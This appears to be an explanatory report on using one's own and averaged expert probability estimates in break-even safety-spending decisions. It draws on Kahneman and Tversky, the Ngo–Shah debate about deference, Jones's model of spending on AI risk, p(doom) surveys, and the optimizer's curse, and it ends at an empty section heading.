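# Using your own probability estimate and averaged expert estimates in expected-value decisions about safety

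## The decision and the two probabilities

An expected-value decision about safety is a choice whether to pay for a protective measure. The person deciding compares its cost with the loss it might avert, multiplied by the probability that it averts that loss. Governments make such choices about airport security, companies about burglar alarms and computer networks, and charitable funders about hazards that have never happened. The person deciding usually knows the cost but not the probability, and may have two estimates of it, one from their own model of the case and one from averaging what experts say. The measure can be worth paying for under one estimate but not the other. Two reasonable ways of averaging the same experts' estimates can also give different answers.

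### Expected value and break-even

The expected value of an action is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In *Security ROI*, Schneier (2008) applies this to a shop that has a 10% chance each year of a robbery costing $10,000. The expected loss is $1,000 a year, so the owner should pay at most $1,000 a year for something that stops robberies altogether. Few measures do that, and one that cuts the chance by 40%, from 10% to 6%, is worth $400. Halving the chance is worth $500, so if one measure that does this costs $300 and another costs $700, the owner should buy only the first.

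Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, write the same calculation as a formula. The net benefit of a security measure is the probability of a successful attack without it, times the loss from such an attack, times the share of the risk that the measure removes, minus what the measure costs. They count the measure as cost-effective if the result is above zero. The attack probability and the share of risk removed multiply into a single number, the chance that the money averts the loss, and the rule becomes short enough to remember. An investment is worth making when

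(chance it averts the loss) × (loss) > cost.

Dividing both sides by the loss gives the break-even probability, the probability at which the expected benefit equals the cost:

break-even probability = cost ÷ loss.

The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (2010) describes break-even analysis as a variant of cost-benefit analysis in which officials calculate the lowest threat probability at which a policy's benefits would cover its costs, then ask whether they believe the actual probability is higher. This is much easier than estimating the probability itself, since they only have to judge correctly whether it is above the threshold.

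Stewart and Mueller calculated such break-even probabilities for three American measures against a repeat of the September 2001 hijackings. Secondary barriers, which block the way to the cockpit while its door is open, cost $13.5 million a year for the whole US fleet and pay for themselves if the annual probability of an otherwise successful attack exceeds 0.5%, or one attack in 200 years. The programme that arms pilots pays for itself if that probability exceeds 2%. Air marshals, at $1.2 billion a year, pay for themselves only if there are more than two otherwise successful attacks every year. An official who expects such an attack once a century and one who expects it once a decade disagree by a factor of ten, but both should buy the barriers and refuse to pay for the marshals at that price. Their estimates lead to different decisions only on arming pilots, which is worth the money at the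 second official's estimate but not at the first's.

These thresholds apply only to the attack probability, because Stewart and Mueller had already estimated how much risk each measure removes. When a measure's effectiveness is as uncertain as the attack probability, it is simpler to set the threshold on the product of the two.

The rule also treats a loss of $10 billion as exactly a thousand times as bad as a loss of $10 million. Expected utility theory, the general account of rational choice under uncertainty, doesn't require this. Under the theory, a rational person chooses the act with the highest expected utility, where utility is defined by how strongly the person prefers an outcome (Briggs 2014, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A shopkeeper who would be bankrupted by one robbery can therefore sensibly pay more than the expected dollar loss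 for protection. Stewart and Mueller answer that governments and large corporations can absorb losses that would ruin an individual, so governments normally reason in plain expected values; the US Office of Management and Budget requires cost-benefit analyses to do so. Someone who thinks very large losses are disproportionately bad can still use the simple rule by entering a larger figure for the loss, which lowers the break-even probability.

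Schneier is much less comfortable with the method when events are rare and expensive. He imagines the manager of a chlorine plant trying to price the risk of a deadly explosion. The damage might be $100 million or $10 billion, and the annual chance could be one in 100,000 or one in 10 million. All of these figures are guesses, and depending on which ones the manager picks, he can justify spending anything from $10 to $100,000 a year. Schneier would still use the calculation as a rough guide, but he would distrust any version from people with something to sell.

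### The running example

The later sections use the example of a funder who can spend $20 million on a safety programme against a hazard that would cause a $10 billion loss. The break-even probability is $20 million divided by $10 billion, which is 0.2%, or one in 500.

The money averts the loss only if the hazard arises and the programme then works. The probabilities of these two events can be multiplied because the second is conditional on the hazard having arisen. The funder puts the chance of the hazard at 10% and the chance that the programme then prevents the loss at 20%. The funder has also asked two experts for their estimates.

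| | Chance the hazard arises | Chance the programme then prevents the loss | Chance the money averts the loss | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | 10% | 20% | 2% | $200 million | +$180 million |
| Expert A | 20% | 0.1% | 0.02% | $2 million | −$18 million |
| Expert B | 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% | $2 million | −$18 million |

Break-even: 0.2%. The figures are hypothetical, and later sections reuse them unchanged.

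The funder's estimate of 2% is ten times the break-even probability, so paying is the better choice under the funder's own model. Each expert's estimate of 0.02% is a tenth of the break-even probability, so keeping the money is better under any of the experts' models.

The experts agree only in the column that matters for the decision. Expert A thinks the hazard is twice as likely as the funder does, but regards the programme as close to useless. Even if the hazard were certain, the programme would be worth only 0.1% of $10 billion on Expert A's figures, which is $10 million, half its price. The funder could therefore persuade Expert A only by showing that the programme works better than Expert A thinks. Expert B shares the funder's estimate of the programme's effectiveness exactly, but thinks the hazard is so unlikely that even a flawless programme would be worth only $10 million. To persuade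 Expert B, the funder would have to show that the hazard is more likely.

Some of the rules for combining estimates use odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.111; 20% corresponds to 1 to 4, or 0.25; 0.1% corresponds to 1 to 999. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, so odds of 0.25 give 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%. Small probabilities are nearly equal to their odds (odds of 1 to 4,999 are a probability of 0.02%), so the choice of scale hardly matters for stating a single estimate, but it matters a good deal for averaging several.

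### Inside view and all-things-considered estimate

The 2% in the funder's row is an inside view, which here means the estimate an actor reaches from their own model of the case, before deferring to anyone. The actor's all-things-considered estimate also takes into account what other people believe.

An inside view can still use other people's reasons. Suppose Expert B shows the funder a record of similar hazards that caused no harm, and the funder finds it convincing and lowers 10% to 6%. The 6% is still an inside view, because the funder lowered the estimate because of the evidence itself. Suppose instead that the funder finds no fault in the original 10% but lowers it anyway because Expert B is usually right about such things. That is deference, and the lower figure is the funder's all-things-considered estimate. Real cases can be less clear-cut. The economist Robin Hanson, in a comment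 that the EA Forum's *Independent impression* recounts, wondered how to classify a fact that someone has looked up in an encyclopedia.

The experts' average is one input to the all-things-considered estimate. A funder may replace the inside view entirely with the experts' figures, ignore those figures, or give some weight to both.

The "inside view" was originally contrasted with a different view, one based on how similar cases turned out. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Defense Department, divides a forecaster's information into two kinds. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information, or base-rate data, concerns how similar cases turned out, such as how novels of that type sell. Kahneman and Tversky found that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty, most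 clearly when they plan. Scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take despite long experience of missing their own deadlines, an error that Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy.

They traced it to what they called an "internal approach", in which the planner studies the parts of the particular problem. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather is good. Each mishap is unlikely, but people are bad at combining the probabilities intuitively. If ten independent mishaps each have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is about 40%. In the "external approach", the planner looks at how long such projects usually take, without trying to work out what will go wrong.

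In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year's work, he asked each member to write down privately how long the draft would take. The answers clustered around two years, with none above two and a half. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how comparable teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. The book took another eight years. Kahneman says that he and Tversky later called the first way of forecasting the inside view and the second the outside view. The term "inside view" was in print by 1993, in Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, which attributes over-optimistic forecasts to an inside view that ties predictions to plans and scenarios.

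The other meaning developed on blogs and forums, including the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. According to the forum's account, Rolf Nelson complained in a 2008 comment on the blog *Overcoming Bias* that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before factoring in everyone else's. Hal Finney asked the blog's readers for suggestions, and Eliezer Yudkowsky offered "independent impression". In 2017 Gregory Lewis, writing on the EA Forum, separated "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered". People also began using the older terms, "inside view" and "outside view", for this distinction. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* records both the forecasting meaning and a second one, which contrasts views a person reaches by individual reasoning alone with views that allow for other reasoners having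 concluded differently. The meaning probably shifted because consulting a base rate and consulting other people both involve stepping back from one's own account of the case. The ambiguity annoyed some writers enough that they proposed dropping the terms. In this report, "inside view" has its forum sense, and "outside view" is best avoided.

A base rate should not be confused with an average of expert estimates. A base rate is a count of what happened in similar cases, while an average of expert estimates summarises what some people think will happen in this one, and they may all be looking at it in the same way. When Kahneman's team was writing a textbook, the members' private estimates of how long it would take, including Fox's, averaged about two years. Fox knew of similar teams, and those that finished at all had taken seven to ten years. He had not thought to use that base rate, and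 averaging his estimate with the others would not have corrected the planning fallacy.

If the funder reached 10% by counting how often comparable hazards have arisen, Kahneman would call that an outside view. It is still the funder's inside view in the sense used here, because the funder deferred to no one. The research on planners' optimism is therefore a reason to check one's own estimate against similar cases, but not by itself a reason to defer to Experts A and B, who may never have looked at a base rate.

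The funder's inside-view estimate is 2%, the two experts each estimate 0.02%, and the decision threshold is 0.2%. By the end, readers should be able to answer three questions about cases like this. Whose probability should the funder act on? If several people's probabilities count, how should the funder combine them? When would acting on the combined figure lead to a choice that the individual estimates don't support?

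## How far the choice of probability changes the answer

Before asking whose probability to trust, the funder should check whether the choice matters, by working out the decision separately under each estimate. As with the cockpit barriers and the air marshals, estimates that all fall on the same side of break-even give the same answer. Any weighted average of the estimates lies between the lowest and the highest, so averaging can't overturn an answer they all share. (This is true of averages of the overall estimate. It can fail when someone averages the parts of an estimate separately, which a later section takes up.)

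In the running example, paying is the better choice at the funder's estimate of 2%, but keeping the money is better at the experts' 0.02%. The funder therefore has to decide how much weight to give each estimate, though perhaps not very precisely.

### The weight at which the answer flips

The simplest way to combine the estimates is a linear average, which is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities. Let w be the weight on the funder's own overall estimate, with the rest going to the experts. It makes no difference how the experts' weight is split, since both arrive at 0.02%. The combined probability is

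w × 2% + (1 − w) × 0.02%.

This equals the break-even probability of 0.2% when w = (0.2 − 0.02) ÷ (2 − 0.02), which is 1/11, or about 9.1%.

| Weight on the funder's estimate | Combined probability | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02% | $2 million | −$18 million |
| 5% | 0.119% | $11.9 million | −$8.1 million |
| 9.1% (1/11) | 0.2% | $20 million | 0 |
| 20% | 0.416% | $41.6 million | +$21.6 million |
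| 33.3% (equal weights) | 0.68% | $68 million | +$48 million |
| 50% | 1.01% | $101 million | +$81 million |
| 100% | 2% | $200 million | +$180 million |

We can get the same threshold by treating the programme as a bet that gains $180 million if the funder's estimate is right and loses $18 million if the experts' estimate is right. A bet that pays ten to one is worth taking if the chance of winning is above one in eleven, or about 9%. A funder who trusts the experts nine times as much as their own model gives that model a weight of 10%, so they should still pay for the programme. They don't need to settle whether the model's weight should be 30% or 60%, because both are far above the threshold.

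The funder's estimate has this much influence because expected benefits add up in dollars. With equal weights, the funder's third contributes about $66.7 million to the expected benefit, and each expert's third contributes about $0.7 million. A low estimate lowers the average almost entirely by taking weight away from the high one, so the experts can't lower it much further by becoming more certain. If both cut their estimates from 0.02% to exactly zero, the weight needed on the funder's estimate would rise only from 9.1% to 10%. If the funder's estimate doubled to 4% instead, the weight needed would fall to 4.5%.

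When the low estimates are far below break-even, the weight needed on the highest estimate is roughly the break-even probability divided by that estimate. A larger potential loss lowers the break-even probability, and so lowers the weight needed. If the hazard would cost $50 billion instead of $10 billion, break-even would be 0.04% and the funder's model would need only 1% of the weight. The disagreement affects the decision only for losses between $1 billion, below which even the funder's estimate wouldn't justify the programme, and $100 billion, above which the experts' figures would.

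This should make the funder a little uneasy. An estimate from someone who claimed a 50% chance that the money would avert the loss could be enough to justify the funding, even with less than 0.4% of the weight in the average. When losses are large, a linear average is only about as trustworthy as its highest estimate, which in this example is the funder's own. Other averaging rules give a single high estimate less influence, and a later section compares them.

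### Deferring to one confident researcher

In 2022, two AI researchers disagreed sharply about how much the choice of probability matters. They were commenting on Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an EA Forum post about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky's views deserve no more deference than those of any other intelligent person who has thought seriously about the subject.

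Richard Ngo objected that deference mainly helps people see which ideas to take seriously, and that the exact probabilities matter much less. Rohin Shah, a research scientist on DeepMind's safety team for artificial general intelligence, replied that this might be true for researchers, but that people who are making decisions now do need the probabilities.

Ngo doubted that many decisions are so sensitive. Even if Yudkowsky's probabilities for his biggest claims were twice what they should be, Ngo thought that a factor of two in cost-effectiveness should rarely reverse a decision to fund AI alignment (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), given everything else that is uncertain. The running example fits this, since halving the funder's 2% still leaves it at five times break-even. Another commenter pointed out that a factor of two can matter more in nuclear policy, where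 there are arguments that each available strategy could itself lead to war. When an action has large expected benefits and large expected harms, doubling one of them can change the sign of the total. Ngo answered that in alignment, at least, people trying to do good should avoid actions whose expected benefits and harms are that close.

Shah replied that the differences are often far larger than twofold. One of his examples was whether funders should move nearly all their biosecurity money to AI. He took Yudkowsky's probability of doom from AI to be something like 99.99%. Biosecurity work aimed at preventing extinction matters only if AI doesn't cause extinction anyway. At 99.99%, the chance that it doesn't is one in 10,000, so the work's value falls 10,000-fold. Shah's own probability was below 50%, which cuts the value less than twofold.

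Shah said he had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand, not from Yudkowsky himself, and that it might exclude some possibilities. A commenter in the same thread guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was around 95%, and that 99.99% was the chance of doom "without miracles", meaning if none of his claims is too pessimistic. At 95%, the biosecurity work would still matter in only one world in 20, less than a tenth as often as on Shah's own estimate.

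Ngo and Shah differ partly because one was looking at the chance of doom and the other at the chance of survival. Raising the chance of doom from 50% to 99.99% roughly doubles it, but divides the chance of survival by 5,000. A project whose value depends on doom being likely is therefore worth about twice as much at the higher figure, while one whose value depends on survival loses nearly all its value.

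Ngo's own calculation concerned an organisation to support Yudkowsky's research. He claimed that its value depends mainly on whether a few key claims behind that research are correct. For the sake of argument, he supposed that Yudkowsky gives those claims a 90% chance and that he himself gives them 10%. Complete deference to one or the other would then change the organisation's value ninefold. But hardly anyone proposes complete deference. Ngo halved Yudkowsky's 90% to correct for overconfidence, gave the result 30% of the weight, and left the remaining 70% on his own 10%:

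0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205.

Without any deference to Yudkowsky the figure is 0.1, so partial deference roughly doubles it. Ngo thought that was a small difference.

He got a small difference because he was valuing one organisation and held fixed how much good it would do if the claims were true. People could then disagree only about how likely the claims were to be true, and estimates of 10% and 90% differ by a factor of nine. Shah compared the organisation with all other alignment work, and he let people disagree about how useful each would be. He guessed that Yudkowsky would expect his own work, with the right support, to reduce the risk by about 10 percentage points, and the rest of the field, even fully funded, to reduce it by no more than 0.01 points. That makes the organisation 1,000 times as important as everything else. Shah himself thought it was 10 to 100 times *less*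 important, so the two estimates differ by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Shah's figures for Yudkowsky are guesses based on hearsay. Ngo called them "pretty wild" and possibly uncharitable, and Shah acknowledged that the people he had heard them from might have misspoken or misremembered.

Shah's factors also describe complete deference, and partial deference greatly shrinks some of them. Suppose a funder gives 30% of the weight to the 99.99% estimate of doom and 70% to an even chance of doom. The averaged chance that biosecurity work will matter is then about 35%, compared with 50% without any deference. The two estimates of that chance differ 5,000-fold, but averaging them lowers the funder's figure by only about 30%, because a person who thinks an action is nearly worthless can reduce its average value by no more than the share of the weight they are given.

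Deference can change the answer much more when the person deferred to also thinks the action is far more valuable. Suppose that in Ngo's example, Yudkowsky thinks the organisation would do 100 times as much good as Ngo expects if the claims are true. The sum becomes 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 13.6, which is 136 times Ngo's original figure. The factor of 100 is invented, but any disagreement about usefulness would enter the sum as a multiplier like this, and Ngo's version doesn't include one.

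Shah objected to Ngo's method by applying it to a more familiar charity question: how deworming (giving people drugs against parasitic worms) compares with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. If one person thinks the supporters of deworming are 70% likely to be right and another thinks 50%, then by Ngo's method the two people differ by a factor of only 1.4 about the value of deworming. Shah thought something had clearly gone wrong in this reasoning. The method also seemed to imply that no action could be more than about ten times as valuable as another that some critic preferred, since a 90% chance of being right is only nine times a 10% chance.

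Ngo replied that one action can certainly be thousands of times better than another within a single worldview (a connected set of beliefs that comes with its own advice), but his claim was about dividing resources between worldviews. Giving a worldview even 1% of the money means acting as if its favourite projects were roughly comparable with everyone else's, which he considered desirable. He would typically give an arbitrary critic well under 0.1% of his deference. Shah accepted that this was a reasonable way to defer, but noted that cutting someone's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 would still move a fifth of the budget.

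Ngo's reply works for a funder with a budget to divide, an approach examined in a later section. It doesn't help a funder who has to accept or refuse one programme at a fixed price. That funder needs to know both how likely the worrying view is to be right and how much good the programme would do if it is. Expert A thinks the hazard is twice as likely as the funder does, so someone who considered only likelihood would mistake A for the programme's strongest supporter.

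### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Shah and Ngo used made-up numbers in their argument. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) worked through a full model in which the size of the risk and how effectively spending reduces it are separate inputs, so a reader can change one at a time.

Jones imagines a typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. After a period of T years, AI either kills everyone or doesn't. If it doesn't, the person goes on to enjoy the rest of their life. Spending a share x of income each year brings the probability of extinction to

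δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of that risk that money could eliminate. The last term shrinks as spending grows, quickly at first and then more slowly, at a rate set by α. Even unlimited spending leaves a risk of (1 − φ)δ₀. The person should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by reducing the risk as it would if spent on consumption.

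Nobody has intuitions about α, so Jones derives it from ξ, the fraction of the eliminable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on reducing it. His baseline assumes a 1% risk after ten years, half of which can be eliminated, and sets ξ at one half. It values a life at $10 million, which is about 180 years of average consumption and in line with the figures that US agencies use for safety rules. The baseline gives no weight to future generations, so the result is what a purely selfish population should spend.

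The answer is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| 20% of the risk eliminable instead of 50% | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% eliminable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the eliminable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
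| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Future people counted, as many as are alive today | 29.5% | 0.56% |

These shares are enormous because of the value of life. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have 30 left when the risk arrives, and after discounting, those years are worth about 120 years' consumption today. Avoiding a 1% chance of losing them is therefore worth 1.2 years' income. Half of the risk can be eliminated, so someone should be willing to give up 0.6 of a year's income to do that. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3% and led Americans to cut economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP, though he adds that there is little to suggest that 4% was the right amount.

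For equal proportional cuts from the baseline, the size of the risk changes the best spending exactly as much as the share of the risk that money can eliminate, and more than the speed at which money reduces it. The risk, δ₀, and the eliminable share, φ, appear in the equation for the best spending only multiplied together, so halving either one lowers spending to 8.3%. Jones doesn't report the result of halving the speed, ξ, but solving his equation with ξ at 0.25 gives about 11%. The lowest spending in the table, 5.9%, comes from reducing the eliminable share, but that row cuts the share by a factor of 2.5, while the low-risk row only halves the risk.

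Raising ξ to 80% also lowers the optimal level of spending, from 15.8% to 12.5%. When spending is that effective, society needs less of it to remove most of the risk that can be removed. So although better safety measures make the first dollar more valuable, they don't always justify a larger budget.

A low enough value of any of the three inputs makes the best amount of spending zero. Jones shows that this happens roughly when the product of ξ, T and the willingness to pay is less than one. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. Cutting either the eliminable share or ξ to a fifth of its baseline lowers the product to 0.6, and cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% lowers it to 0.3, so in each case society should spend nothing. Under the exact condition, the break-even risk is about 0.24% over the decade if the other inputs stay at their baseline. Since δ₀ and φ matter only as a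 product, the eliminable part of the risk must then exceed about 0.12% for any spending to be worthwhile. This is the same kind of threshold as the funder's 0.2%.

Jones then varied the inputs together in 10 million simulations. He drew the risk evenly from 0% to 2%, the eliminable share from 0 to 1 and ξ from 0 to 0.99, and also varied the value of life and the length of the period. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%.

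The 8.1% is an average across runs, each of which gives the best amount for a society that knows all the inputs. That average generally differs from the best amount for a society that doesn't know them, so it shouldn't be read as what an uncertain society should spend. If only δ₀ and φ are uncertain, with the same even ranges, the expected benefit depends on the average of their product. That average is 0.5%, as in the baseline, so the society should spend 15.8% of GDP, even though spending nothing would be best under some of the possible values. The high-risk possibilities outweigh the low-risk ones for the same reason that the funder's 2% outweighed the experts' 0.02%.

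The weakest inputs are φ and ξ. Jones doesn't derive either baseline of 0.5 from evidence about what safety spending has achieved, and his simulations cover nearly the whole range from useless to perfect. He told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. The model is more useful for showing that spending would be a mistake only if the risk were very small or the money did very little to reduce it.

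### What experts estimate the risk from AI to be

The figure that writers on AI risk quote most often dates from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which asked several differently worded questions about extinction. One asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered that question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers.

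Newer figures come from smaller or less representative groups. In February 2026, before a summit of leading people in AI safety and existential risk, 59 attendees gave estimates and agreed to make them public. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The question didn't single out AI as the cause, and people who devote their careers to a danger probably rate it higher than others do.

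Growiec and Prettner report in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) that the mean estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus in March 2026 was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. They attribute about 3 percentage points of that to AI. Metaculus is open to the public, so its users aren't necessarily experts in AI.

The highest mean, 50.5%, comes from the audience at a public event at Harvard, who answered an adapted version of the 2023 question before the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap between this mean and the researchers' to who chose to attend, and some of it to changed wording and more than two years of AI progress. Because attendance explains so much of the gap, the mean is better evidence about who goes to such events than about the risk.

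| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, any cause | 25% | 34% |
| Metaculus users | March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100, any cause | – | 5%, about 3 points from AI |
| Harvard audience | 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | in the 40–60% band | 50.5% |
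| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | 5% | 16.2% |

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. Their median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, so their answers shouldn't count as 241 separate opinions.

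All these averages are far above the 0.24% break-even risk in Jones's model, but they imply different levels of spending. His equation gives about a third of GDP a year at the researchers' median of 5%, and about 44% at their mean of 16.2%. The mean is about three times the median but raises spending by only about a third, because the first dollars spent remove the risk that is cheapest to remove.

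But these comparisons overstate the case for spending, because Jones's calculation covers a risk within about ten years, while the surveys either run to 2100 or set no date. If the 3 percentage points that Growiec and Prettner attribute to AI were spread evenly over the rest of the century, the risk in each decade would be about 0.4%, which is only slightly above break-even. The surveys also treat permanent disempowerment as equivalent to extinction, but disempowerment may leave people alive, and Jones's calculation values only lives.

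Individual experts disagree enough to reverse the decision. Growiec and Prettner list an estimate below 0.01% from Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and at that probability Jones's selfish society would spend nothing. *The Economics of p(doom)* also cites a 2025 survey by Field, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, as identifying two camps, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Field found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. If experts are split this way, an average estimate falls between the two camps and may reflect the views of few people in either.

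A funder needs to know how much safety spending could reduce the risk of a catastrophe, as well as how likely experts think the catastrophe is. Two experts might both answer 5%, but one might think that safety spending could eliminate half of the risk and the other that it could eliminate a thousandth. On Jones's other baseline figures, the first should favour spending about a third of GDP and the second should favour spending nothing.

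## Correcting the actor's own estimate

Because the funder's 2% dominates a linear average, any error in it strongly affects the result. People usually overestimate their own project's chances, even when they try to judge them honestly, partly because of how they plan and partly because of how they chose the project. The funder should correct for this before combining the 2% with other estimates.

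### Starting from similar projects

Kahneman and Tversky's 1977 report gave planners a procedure for correcting their optimism. The planner chooses a class of comparable cases, finds out how they turned out, and makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand. The planner then moves that estimate towards the class average, and moves it further if such estimates have predicted past results poorly. If such estimates have had no predictive value, the planner should use the average.

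Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, helped turn this into a budgeting method called reference-class forecasting. His article *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), first published in 2006, describes how the British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi had collected the cost overruns of completed projects. Of the road projects, 40% had overrun by no more than 10%, and 80% by no more than 32%. Under the method, a planner who accepts a 50% chance of going over budget on a new road adds 15% to the estimate, and one who accepts only a 20% chance adds 32%.

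Planners in the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland have also used the method, according to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016*. The study quotes Kahneman calling it "the single most important piece of advice" for more accurate forecasting. Neither its adoption nor Kahneman's endorsement shows that budgets improved, but the overruns show that the original estimates were too low on average and that a planner could have known roughly by how much.

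In the running example, an overrun would hardly matter. Adding 32% to the programme's $20 million cost raises the break-even probability from 0.2% to 0.264%, which is still far below 2%. The funder should worry more about the 20% chance that the programme works if the hazard arises. A hazard that has never happened has no record, but the funder can count how often attempts to prevent other disasters have succeeded.

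### The option that looks best

Even if the funder's estimates are right on average, the programmes it chooses will tend to do worse than estimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this follows from choosing the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is usually the highest partly because the option is good and partly because the error in the estimate happened to be favourable.

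The size of the effect depends on how many options there are and how much they really differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives results for three options, measured in standard deviations of each estimate's error (a standard deviation measures the typical size of an error).

| Gap between the true values of neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
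|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Because of a simulation error, the original paper put the disappointment at only 0.22 for a gap of 1. Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook passage that puts the disappointment at about two standard deviations when there are 30 equally good options. If the funder picked this programme from 30 that were really equally good, and a typical error was a factor of about three in either direction, two such errors would multiply to a factor of about ten. That is enough to make a programme that only breaks even look like one with a 2% chance of averting the loss.

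Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the choice may still be good. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, and the only mistake is to expect it to do as well as estimated. But that mistake matters to a funder who has to compare the estimate with a fixed cost. The choice can also be wrong if some estimates are much rougher than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post imagined ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled correctly. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is 45 plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. In the commenter's draw, one of the nine was labelled 60, so anyone who trusted the labels would have chosen it over the box with 50 coins.

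### Shrinking an estimate towards the average

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what was known beforehand. Let μ be the programme's true value. Before studying the programme, the funder expects μ to be near m, the average for similar programmes, with variance τ² (the square of the standard deviation). The study produces an estimate V, which equals μ plus an error with mean zero and variance σ². Assume that both the true values and the errors are normally distributed (they follow bell curves).

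Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible μ by the probability of seeing the estimate V if that μ were true. The result is proportional to

exp[−(μ − m)²/2τ² − (V − μ)²/2σ²].

This is another bell curve, and its mean is at its peak, where the slope of the exponent is zero:

(m − μ)/τ² + (V − μ)/σ² = 0.

Solving for μ gives the corrected estimate:

m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (V − m).

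The fraction is the share of the variation between estimates that comes from real differences between programmes. If most of the variation comes from errors, the fraction is small and the corrected estimate stays close to the average. If the prior is right, this correction removes the optimizer's curse. The corrected estimate is then the average true value of all the programmes that would have produced the same original estimate, so choosing the programme with the highest corrected estimate adds no bias.

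Suppose that similar programmes had on average a 5% chance of preventing the loss, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that the errors in the funder's own estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points. The correction then keeps 25 ÷ (25 + 100), or one fifth, of the gap between the funder's estimate and the average. The funder's 20% is 15 points above average, so the correction keeps 3 points and lowers the estimate to 8%. The bell curve is only an approximation, since it gives some programmes a negative chance of working. With a 10% chance of the hazard, the chance that the money averts the loss falls from 2% to 0.8%. That is still four times break-even, but the weight the funder's estimate needs in an average with the experts' estimates rises from 9% to 23%.

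A worse record would reverse the decision. If similar programmes averaged only 1%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the same calculation would give about 1.2%. The chance of averting the loss would then be 0.12%, and the programme would cost more than it was worth. These records are invented, and later sections continue to use the funder's figure of 2%.

The funder may not need an exact record of how often such programmes work. If the hazard has a 10% chance of occurring, the programme breaks even at a 2% chance of working. The corrected estimate always lies between the average success rate for such programmes and the funder's own estimate of 20%, so paying is justified if the funder can judge that the average is above 2%.

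Shrinkage isn't always an improvement, though. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared several other ways of correcting the measured effect of the best-performing option in randomised experiments, and found that none was best in every case. When the options' true effects differed a lot, taking the winner's result at face value worked best, as Smith and Winkler's table would suggest.

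### Karnofsky's objection to explicit estimates

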